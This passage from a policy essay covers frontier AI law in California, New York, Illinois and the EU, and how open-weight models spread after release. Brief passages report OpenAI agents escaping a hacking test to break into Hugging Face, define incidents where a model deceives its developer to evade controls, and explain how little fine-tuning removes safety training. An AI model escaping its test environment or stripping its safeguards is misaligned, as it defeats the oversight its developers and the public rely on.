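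The European Commission can demand some of the hidden information, and its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered several of these subjects. A government without such powers depends on employees who speak up and on outsiders who happen to notice something, as Transluce did. Even with full access, an inspector would struggle to tell whether a developer had kept a model's reasoning out of training, because that would require examining the code and records of a training run that may have ended months earlier.

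## Which developer norms have become law

In September 2025 California's legislators required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. They declared in the statute, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), that the major developers had already made this "an industry best practice" but that not all developers reported enough. It was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that repeat much of its text. The EU has tied some of the same practices to legal duties through a code that companies sign voluntarily.

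### Four routes from norm to law

A legislature can make a voluntary practice mandatory. For example, developers used to disclose accidents only when they chose to, but California's SB 53 now requires them to report some kinds to the state within 15 days.

A law can also make each company publish its own rules and then penalise it for breaking them. American privacy law has long worked roughly like this. A website could mostly decide what to promise about its visitors' data, but it could be penalised for breaking the promise. Legislators don't need to know what good safety practice is to use this method, but a company can protect itself by promising very little.

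Courts can turn a common practice into a duty through negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. In 1928 two American tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale. Neither had a working radio, so the crews missed the storm warnings. Tug owners had not generally adopted radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand found the tugs at fault anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution. Common practice is evidence of what careful people do, but it doesn't settle the matter. A developer would be in a weak position in court if it skipped a test all its rivals run, but it could still lose even if it ran the same tests as everyone else.

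California nearly wrote this duty into a statute. Senate Bill 1047 would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*), but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Ordinary negligence law still applies, and all three state laws expressly leave it intact. But courts can apply it only after someone has suffered harm, and no American court appears to have decided what reasonable care requires of a developer whose model contributes to a catastrophe.

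Finally, a law can refer to a document that someone else writes and updates. Many American states require new buildings to follow an electrical code that a private association revises every three years. The EU uses this method for frontier models. SB 53 uses a weak form of it, because a developer must describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" but doesn't have to adopt any particular one.

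### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, as CSET summarises. It gives little detail on how to do this. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and others, provides more. Its measures for signatories include writing, following and updating a safety framework.

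Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must meet the Act's duties either way. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply, while companies that don't sign have to show this another way. Both can be fined under the Act. The code therefore gives a norm some legal force without making it the only lawful way to comply.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw at any time.

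The code's standard is meant to rise over time. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says in its safety chapter that signatories will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If leading developers find a better way to test for dangerous abilities, the others can't easily defend using the old one.

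### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

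| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Protection for safety staff who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

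In each state, a developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, and only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. The penalties are small. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, California's maximum is less than half an hour's revenue and a tiny fraction of what the EU could fine it. The publicity from a state lawsuit and the documents disclosed in court would probably hurt the company more than the penalty.

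The three laws also do not cover most of the Chinese industry. Epoch AI estimates that no Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October 2026, so none of them would apply to Kimi K3, even when someone in New York uses it.

New York's legislators originally wanted a much stricter law. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The legislature's *A. 9449* dropped that prohibition and replaced the act's text with one close to California's. It also set up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must pay for the office and file a disclosure statement with it.

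Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be read on its premises and that no notes be taken. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

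Assembly Bill 1405, a more modest proposal introduced in California in 2025, would make auditors enrol in a public registry before carrying out AI audits that state law requires. The registry would help companies find auditors and help the public complain about bad ones. But SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the registry alone would not make any frontier developer hire an auditor.

### Incidents that may not count

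The norm of disclosing incidents became much narrower when it was written into law. Under all three statutes, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

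OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. A prosecutor could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the test they escaped from was designed to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the prosecutor would also have to show an increased risk of catastrophe. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal seems even further from the definition of a reportable incident. Two of the most important incidents of 2026 may therefore not have been reportable in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

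New York's original text was broader. It covered the theft or escape of weights, as well as behaviour that no user had requested, provided the incident gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been hurt. This seems the better definition, because a regulator can learn from near misses before people die.

### Promises without a statute

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Companies' record on a similar White House pledge from 2023 was uneven.

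The accord will be easier to check than the 2023 pledge in one respect, since a company either names an outside auditor or doesn't. It will be harder to tell whether a board committee ever overrules a chief executive. Illinois will also require audits of signatories with large enough models from 2028, so by signing they agree to start early on something they will mostly have to do anyway.

A broken promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order after the agency accused it of breaking its privacy promises. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

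The day after the accord, an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The FTC had not announced any charges. To bring a case over a safety promise, it would have to show that the promise misled consumers about something that mattered to them. That is plausible for a claim that a chatbot is safe for children, but much less so for a promise about how a company will train its next model, because few customers read such promises. A company that openly changes its policy, as Anthropic did in February, is even harder to accuse of deception.

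### Whether Congress will override the states

A federal statute can override state law, which American lawyers call pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, Peltz and Lawrence (2025) were already warning businesses in the state about the national debate, in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*.

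In July 2026, DLA Piper (2026) described the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from two federal legislators. It would have the federal government license and oversee private organisations that audit large frontier developers. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. Congress does not appear to have since passed any law that overrides the three state statutes.

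The states have prepared for a federal law. California and New York can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own, and developers can then meet the state's reporting duty by following it. Breaking the federal standard would also violate state law. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires comparable audits. These clauses would avoid duplicate paperwork, but they wouldn't keep the state laws in force if Congress overrode them without replacing them. Developers' frameworks would then be voluntary again in the United States, though not for models they sell in Europe.

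### What remains outside the law

| Norm | What the law requires | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | How strict it is |
| Outside testing | A compliance audit in Illinois from 2028, and outside evaluation in many cases under the EU code | In California and New York, whether to use outsiders at all |
| Disclosing incidents | Reports to the authorities about the gravest ones | Telling the public, and in the US reporting most near misses |
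| Staged release | No specific duty | Whether to do it and how |
| When to pause | Signatories of the EU code go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable | What counts as acceptable, and stopping because AI in general is too dangerous |
| What to keep unpublished | A risk summary when a large US developer publishes a frontier model's weights | Whether to publish the weights, or dangerous research findings |
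| Keeping a model's reasoning out of training | No duty in the three state laws | The developer's choice |

The norms in the lower half of the table would cost developers the most money, since they concern whether to release or build a model at all. They are also the least settled. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a model is safe enough to publish its weights. One company can publish, with little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Legislators can hardly copy a norm that developers don't share, so they would have to write their own rule on this question.

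### Does law freeze a norm?

Critics worry that a statute will lock in a practice just as engineers are learning to do better. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this argument about compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by "thinking" for longer before it replied. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They also list questions that a threshold leaves open, such as whether to count the computing power used to generate training data or repeat a failed run. They would prefer a law that covers companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing power, whatever kind of models they build.

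SB 53 only partly answers this objection. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and it uses revenue to identify large companies. But a company has to pass 10^26 FLOP before its revenue matters, and its framework has to cover only models above that threshold. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

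The content of the norms is much easier to change than the thresholds. Companies write their own frameworks and have to review them every year, and the EU will review its code at least every two years. If anything, American developers have too much freedom to change their rules. In California, a company that weakens its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

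### Does law produce only paperwork?

The objection that the law only requires paperwork is stronger. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting weights, but sets no minimum for any of them. A company can therefore comply by publishing a framework that commits it to almost nothing. It can also keep its legal commitments separate from its voluntary goals. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document. Two months later, it removed the pause pledge from that policy.

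Even when the law clearly requires a developer to follow its own rules, people can disagree about what the rules mean. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Companies that draft their own rules have an incentive to leave such ambiguities in. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case.

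Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) argues that audits will move companies from documenting their processes to showing that those processes work. That seems partly right, since an auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, which outsiders can't easily find out today. But the auditor's task is to check whether the company follows its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year.

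### Do the companies write the rules?

The origins of the laws don't suggest that the industry simply wrote them. A California Legislature analysis names three advocacy groups as the sources of SB 53, and none of them is an AI company. But the bill became milder as it passed through the legislature. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept assessments of internal models out of public view, according to another legislative analysis. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals had included audits and a "kill switch" for some models.

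The Illinois bill passed by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate with the backing of AI companies, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). A careful company gains when its rivals have to be careful too, so industry support doesn't prove that a law is weak. But this law lets companies choose both the rules and the auditor, so the critics seem to be right that developers have a great deal of influence over what they must do, even where they didn't draft the statute.

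### Do norms survive without law?

Defenders of codification reply that the alternative is usually no rule at all, because competition erodes unwritten norms. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report in 2025, its rivals could only complain. A large developer that did this today with a model above the threshold would be breaking California law. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta also published a series of models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Meta had never committed to one in the framework, but SB 53 now requires a summary for any of its models above 10^26 FLOP.

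The same statute did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge, although it had been in force for almost two months. A law of this kind protects the practice of publishing rules but not their strictness, which is what competition weakens most. New York's original prohibition on releases with an unreasonable risk would have set a minimum standard that no company could revise. It would also have forced courts to decide how much risk is unreasonable, with little evidence and no agreement among experts, which may be why none of the three states has such a rule.

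## How open-weight models spread after release

The laws on frontier developers mostly assume that a developer still controls its model. That stops being true once the developer publishes the weights.

### From upload to hosting

A release starts when a developer uploads the weights to a repository, usually Hugging Face. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes there, according to Willison (2026). The model's page shows who published the files, when and on what terms. Hugging Face counts downloads, but it doesn't require an account for most models, so it may have little more than a downloader's internet address.

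Copies of a released model soon appear on other sites. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, links to ModelScope, a Chinese repository that Alibaba runs, and Dell lists K3 for companies that buy its servers. These sites can keep their own records, but nobody keeps a central record of copies that people pass to one another. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and the model kept circulating even after Meta asked websites to remove it.

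Compression makes a model small enough to run on cheaper machines. Rounding each parameter from the usual 16 bits to 4 cuts the files to about a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality. Companies and volunteers do this on their own computers and often upload the result under their own names. The Chinese model that Hugging Face used during the attack by OpenAI's agents was a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, according to news.baeke.info (2026). If someone keeps a compressed model private, there may be no record of it outside that person's computer.

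People who fine-tune open-weight models produce far more models than the original developers do. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) examined 1,981 open-weight models of American and Chinese origin, of which 1,792 were versions that other people had fine-tuned or otherwise derived from official releases. The study traced these versions to their originals using uploaders' declarations and clues such as model names. By mid-2025 Alibaba's Qwen had more derivatives than any other model, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

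The public record of a model's ancestry is often poor. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, but the cards rarely disclosed in a standard way which other models had influenced the model described. Only 21.2% of the models came with an acceptable use policy.

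Fine-tuned versions of a model can be merged without further training. If one person has fine-tuned a model for medicine and another has fine-tuned the same model for French, a third can average the two sets of weights, number by number. The merged model often has some of both skills, and an ordinary computer can merge small models. Hugging Face lets the uploader name both parent models but doesn't require it.

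Other companies host models for customers who don't have the hardware. On 27 July 2026, within about a day of K3's release, OpenRouter was offering it from seven providers, and Willison notes that most charged the same as Moonshot. A host usually has customers' account and payment records, but it may not record what they ask. Featherless, one of K3's hosts, advertises that it keeps no logs of prompts and answers.

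K3's licence requires larger hosting businesses to make an agreement with Moonshot AI, which creates another record. The threshold is $20 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, over any twelve months. The licence exempts internal use, so a bank or an army that runs K3 on its own machines doesn't have to tell Moonshot.

### Why nobody can recall or patch a release

Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". Deleting a model from Hugging Face prevents new downloads there but does not remove existing copies. To recall the model, a government would have to find every copy in every country, including those on offline drives.

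A developer can't reliably patch an open-weight model after release. When a company fixes a hosted model, its customers get the new version the next time they use it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix, but each user decides whether to install it, and someone who benefits from the flaw will keep the old version. The fix doesn't reach fine-tuned or merged models unless the people who made them repeat their work.

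Fine-tuning can also undo a model's safety training, as it did in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. Özcan and colleagues report that users sometimes weaken this training by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. Filters and account bans are harder for a customer to remove, but they work only where a host chooses to use them.

Some models have few safeguards to remove. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

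### The hardware a copy needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' memory. The amount is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, such as K3, needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. Many server chips have 80 gigabytes, so K3 would need at least 18 of them (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). Its actual files are a little larger because the format adds a scaling factor for every 32 parameters and Moonshot probably stores some parts of the model more precisely. This raises the minimum to 20 chips. Conversations also take up memory.

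K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, but this doesn't reduce the memory it needs by much. The next token may use different parameters, so all of the model's parameters have to be available.

According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a free program for running models, K3 barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. It needs at least 16 of the older B200 chips, which have less memory. Moonshot's advice to use 64 or more chips is for commercial services with many users, and the company has not published a minimum, according to Northflank (2026).

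A model with 30 billion parameters needs only 15 gigabytes of memory when each parameter is stored in 4 bits. It fits on one 24-gigabyte graphics card of the kind people buy for video games. Google's Gemma 4, for example, comes in a version with 31 billion parameters.

The largest open models therefore run mostly in data centres, whose owners have premises, electricity contracts and customers. A state can usually find such a host on its own territory. It would struggle to find a small model on a home computer, where the model can run without an internet connection. A well-funded group could still buy a single server and run K3, a large model, in private.

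### How widely people use open models

*The ATOM Report* (2026) counts 2.04 billion downloads of open language models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads from the site. A regulator with a fairly small staff could examine most of the popular models, but it could miss dangerous ones that few people download.

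Chinese models lead by several measures. The figures come from *The ATOM Report*, Hugging Face (2026) and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of which models researchers choose.

| What the source counts | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face over the past year | 41% | Hugging Face |
| New models derived from others, February 2026 | 70% | *The ATOM Report* |
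| Tokens that open models handled through OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% | *The ATOM Report* |
| Open-weight models in research papers that use a single model family | 60.5% | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |

Download counts are a poor measure of use. A model downloaded once may never be run, or it may supply a service with a million customers, and automated systems often download the same files again when they start a new server. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal data to remove duplicates, because the public counts are less precise. Hugging Face's figures also leave out private copies and use through other hosts, as news.baeke.info notes. They don't include downloads from ModelScope, so they may understate China's share.

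It can also be hard to assign a model to one country. DeepSeek made some of its smaller models by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1, so they are partly American. Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads to models from individuals and groups with no clear home country. This figure is hard to reconcile with a Chinese share of 41% unless the two cover different periods or different sets of models.

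The other measures avoid some of these problems but cover unusual groups. OpenRouter's customers are largely software developers who want to switch easily between models. Researchers may pick a model because they can examine its inner workings, although in papers that used a single model family, Qwen still appeared far more often (22% of papers) than Google's Gemma (1.9%) or OpenAI's open models (0.7%). The exact shares are doubtful, but such different measures are unlikely to all be wrong about who leads. This means that regulators in Europe and the United States have little power over the companies behind many of the most widely used open models.

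### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the frontier. It compares models using an index that combines the results of many tests. To measure the lag on each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

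The test is lenient toward open models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and an open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of them to count as having caught up. If an open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind by the stricter test.

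The true lag may be even longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also says that tests could overstate the gap, because outside hosts sometimes run open models badly and lower their scores.

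A lag in months doesn't measure the gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both.

A government worried about hacking needs a more specific measure. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier. The two ends of the range come from different kinds of test:

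- The testers set 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded novice to work for an expert with at least ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier.
- They also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

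The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up at hacking. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI warns that the results do not support conclusions about other abilities or predict whether open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Later tests suggest that this caution was right. In the joint British and American evaluation, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, by then the best open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the frontier.

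Even a model that far behind can be dangerous. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

### What a rule on closed models can achieve

Suppose a government forbids companies to offer closed models above a certain level of hacking ability. If open models remain four to seven months behind and developers keep publishing them, anyone with enough hardware will be able to run an equally capable model within that time, so the rule delays access by a few months. People with only a consumer graphics card would have to wait longer, though Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for such cards match the frontier within a year.

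A lag of a few months can be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. This time helps most with software that a company can update quickly, and would help much less against a danger that takes years to prepare for, such as a new disease.

A rule that keeps closed models off the market could change how far open models lag behind them. If open developers rely heavily on distilling closed models, as the White House says Moonshot did, the rule would slow them too. But if a government holds back closed models for long enough, open developers who can make progress without them will eventually overtake them.

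The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

The delay would last longer if developers stopped publishing their best weights. This is possible because only a few companies can afford to train such models. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a hosted model, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark, although both companies had built their reputations on open releases. China's draft export rules could also give its government some control over the largest releases. But people would still have the models they had already downloaded, and could keep improving them through further training.

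## What the law can reach once weights are public

A government cannot recall published weights, but it can still regulate the developer that publishes a model, the repository that stores the files, companies that modify the model or sell access to it, and the people who use it. All of them are subject to some country's law, though often not the law of the country that is worried about the model.

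### Before release

Governments have the most control before a developer publishes a model, because until then one company holds every copy. China's draft export rules would require developers to file before publishing. The EU asks for less. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning, possibly during training, that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risk, but it doesn't need the Commission's permission to publish.

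If the developer publishes a dangerous model anyway, the Commission can fine it and order it to withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal would stop new downloads from the developer's own page, but a recall would achieve almost nothing. The fine might still make the developer more careful with its next model.

### The developer

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply even to models that are free to download, but the Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of these duties. They don't have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, and foreign providers don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. All open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

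To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The Commission's guidelines add that the developer may not charge for the model. A licence also doesn't qualify if it limits the model to research or requires some commercial users to get a separate licence. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 should qualify because it has the MIT licence. Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because large hosting businesses need an agreement with Moonshot. A model can therefore be open-weight without being open-source under the Act.

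Models with systemic risk lose the exemption completely, and the Act presumes such risk above 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 may well have passed that threshold, because reaching it would have taken only slightly more training tokens than the K2 Team used in the first stage of training a much smaller model.

Above the threshold, open and closed developers have the same duties, but some of those duties fit open models badly. A company that has given its model away can't watch for misuse or block a customer, so it has to do nearly all its safety work before release.

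### The repository

Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, not the repository that stores it. The AI Act's duties for distributors concern high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, a website is liable for illegal files uploaded by others only if it knows about them and fails to act quickly. This liability rarely helps with a frontier model, because a dangerous model can still be legal to publish.

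In the United States, a law known as Section 230 protects websites from most civil claims over what their users post. It probably protects repositories too, but does not block federal prosecutions.

A repository is easier to regulate when the law bans a particular kind of model. The UK's crime and policing legislation makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce sexual images of children. Once a repository's operator is told that it hosts such a model, it has little room to dispute that the model is illegal.

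Broader duties can also affect repositories abroad. Civitai, an American site for sharing image-generating models, blocked British visitors in July 2025 because it found the UK's Online Safety Act too burdensome. British users can still reach the site by disguising their location.

### The company that modifies a model

Someone who fine-tunes a model could in principle take on all the duties of its original developer. That would be hard on the thousands of small companies and volunteers who adapt open models, so the Commission's guidelines use a compute test. A modifier becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if:

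FLOP used for the modification > ⅓ × FLOP used to train the original

A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. It might have to document the extra training data, for example, but not the data the original developer used.

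The largest K2 model took roughly 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a modifier would need to use more than 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of that, to meet the test. Removing a model's safety training takes far less. Ten short examples, each shown to the model several times, come to perhaps 10,000 tokens, or about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP for a model of this kind, which is hundreds of millions of times below the threshold. Averaging the weights of two models involves no training.

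The test therefore measures how much work someone put into a modification, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. It exempts companies that adapt a model harmlessly, as most do, but it also exempts someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result.

Other rules depend on what someone who modifies a model does with it. Under the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little compute it used. A California law passed in 2025 also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

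### Hosts and companies that sell products

Hosts are much easier to find than private users, but the AI Act requires little of them. A company that only runs someone else's model hasn't developed it, so it does not seem to be the model's provider.

Product liability goes further. A revised EU directive treats software as a product, and member states had to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Suppose a Dutch company builds a medical tool on a Chinese open-weight model, and the tool's bad advice injures a patient in Ghent. Regardless of where the model came from, the patient can sue the Dutch company without proving that it was careless, though she has to show that the tool was defective and caused her injury.

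If the tool's maker is outside the EU, the patient can sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative. A distributor becomes liable if it can't name anyone responsible in the EU within a month of being asked. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned model is generally not liable, but a company that builds the model into a product can be.

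This gives companies a good reason to check the open models they use. But the directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, not a business's lost profits. It also helps little when a criminal deliberately uses a model to cause harm.

### The final user

Hacking and fraud are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues on this basis that governments should regulate conduct rather than code. That works well for a bank that uses an open model to judge loan applications, since the regulator knows where to find the bank, but it works badly for a hacker abroad or for harm so severe that punishing someone afterwards is little use.

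A government can also ban possession, as the UK has done for tools that make sexual images of children. The police still need a reason to search somebody's laptop, and few people would accept such a ban for a general-purpose model with millions of honest users.

The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns American companies that they can also violate export controls through how they use a Chinese model. For instance, an engineer who pastes controlled blueprints into a chatbot hosted in China has probably exported them. Running a downloaded copy of the model on her employer's server avoids that problem.

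### Published technology in US export law

US export controls generally don't apply to technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on. This exclusion lets scientists publish in journals, and it also covers weights on a public website. An American developer can therefore publish weights without a licence, even if it might need one to send the same weights, unpublished, to a customer in Brazil.

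BIS wrote this exclusion into its own regulations and has narrowed it before. It still controls some published encryption software and published files that let a machine make gun parts. BIS explains that it controls encryption software because of what the software does, not because of the information it contains. It could try to make the same argument about weights, but it would then face the constitutional question.

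### The control on closed weights

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security tried to restrict exports of the largest closed models' weights, in a rule that it never enforced and has since rescinded. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), created an entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, for models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries or territories would have been exempt, provided the weights didn't go to China or certain other countries and the recipient kept them secure. The entry also applied to weights that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled American chips.

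BIS left published weights out, partly because it knew of no open model trained with that much compute. It also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now", and gave the example of small companies that had built some of the best translation software on them.

The entry's notes linked the control on closed models to the progress of open ones. Let P be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods. A closed model was covered only if its total training reached both 10^26 operations and P. If a company had built it from a published model, it was covered only if one more condition held:

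added training > the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 and 25% of P

(The rule's introduction gives the first number as 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself has 2.5.)

Suppose P is 2 × 10^26 operations, so a quarter of it is 5 × 10^25. A closed model trained from scratch with 1.5 × 10^26 operations needs no licence because it falls below P. If a company takes a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and trains it further, the new weights stay outside the control if it adds 4 × 10^25 operations but are covered if it adds 6 × 10^25.

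Another note dealt with distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A small closed model that learned mostly from a very large closed one could therefore be covered.

The American rule's exemption for closed models no better than public ones is sensible, because a licence for closed weights protects little if anyone can download something as good. The EU's code of practice similarly excuses signatories from its security measures for a model less capable than one with public weights. But under the American rule, a Chinese developer could in effect have loosened US controls by publishing a strong enough model.

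P also measured the computation used in training instead of ability. Since Epoch AI's estimates put every Chinese model far below 10^26 FLOP in October 2026, P was probably far below it too. A closed American model trained inefficiently with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would have needed a licence even if Kimi K3 was better. BIS presumably did not intend this, since it had promised in the rule's introduction to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one.

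### Whether weights are speech

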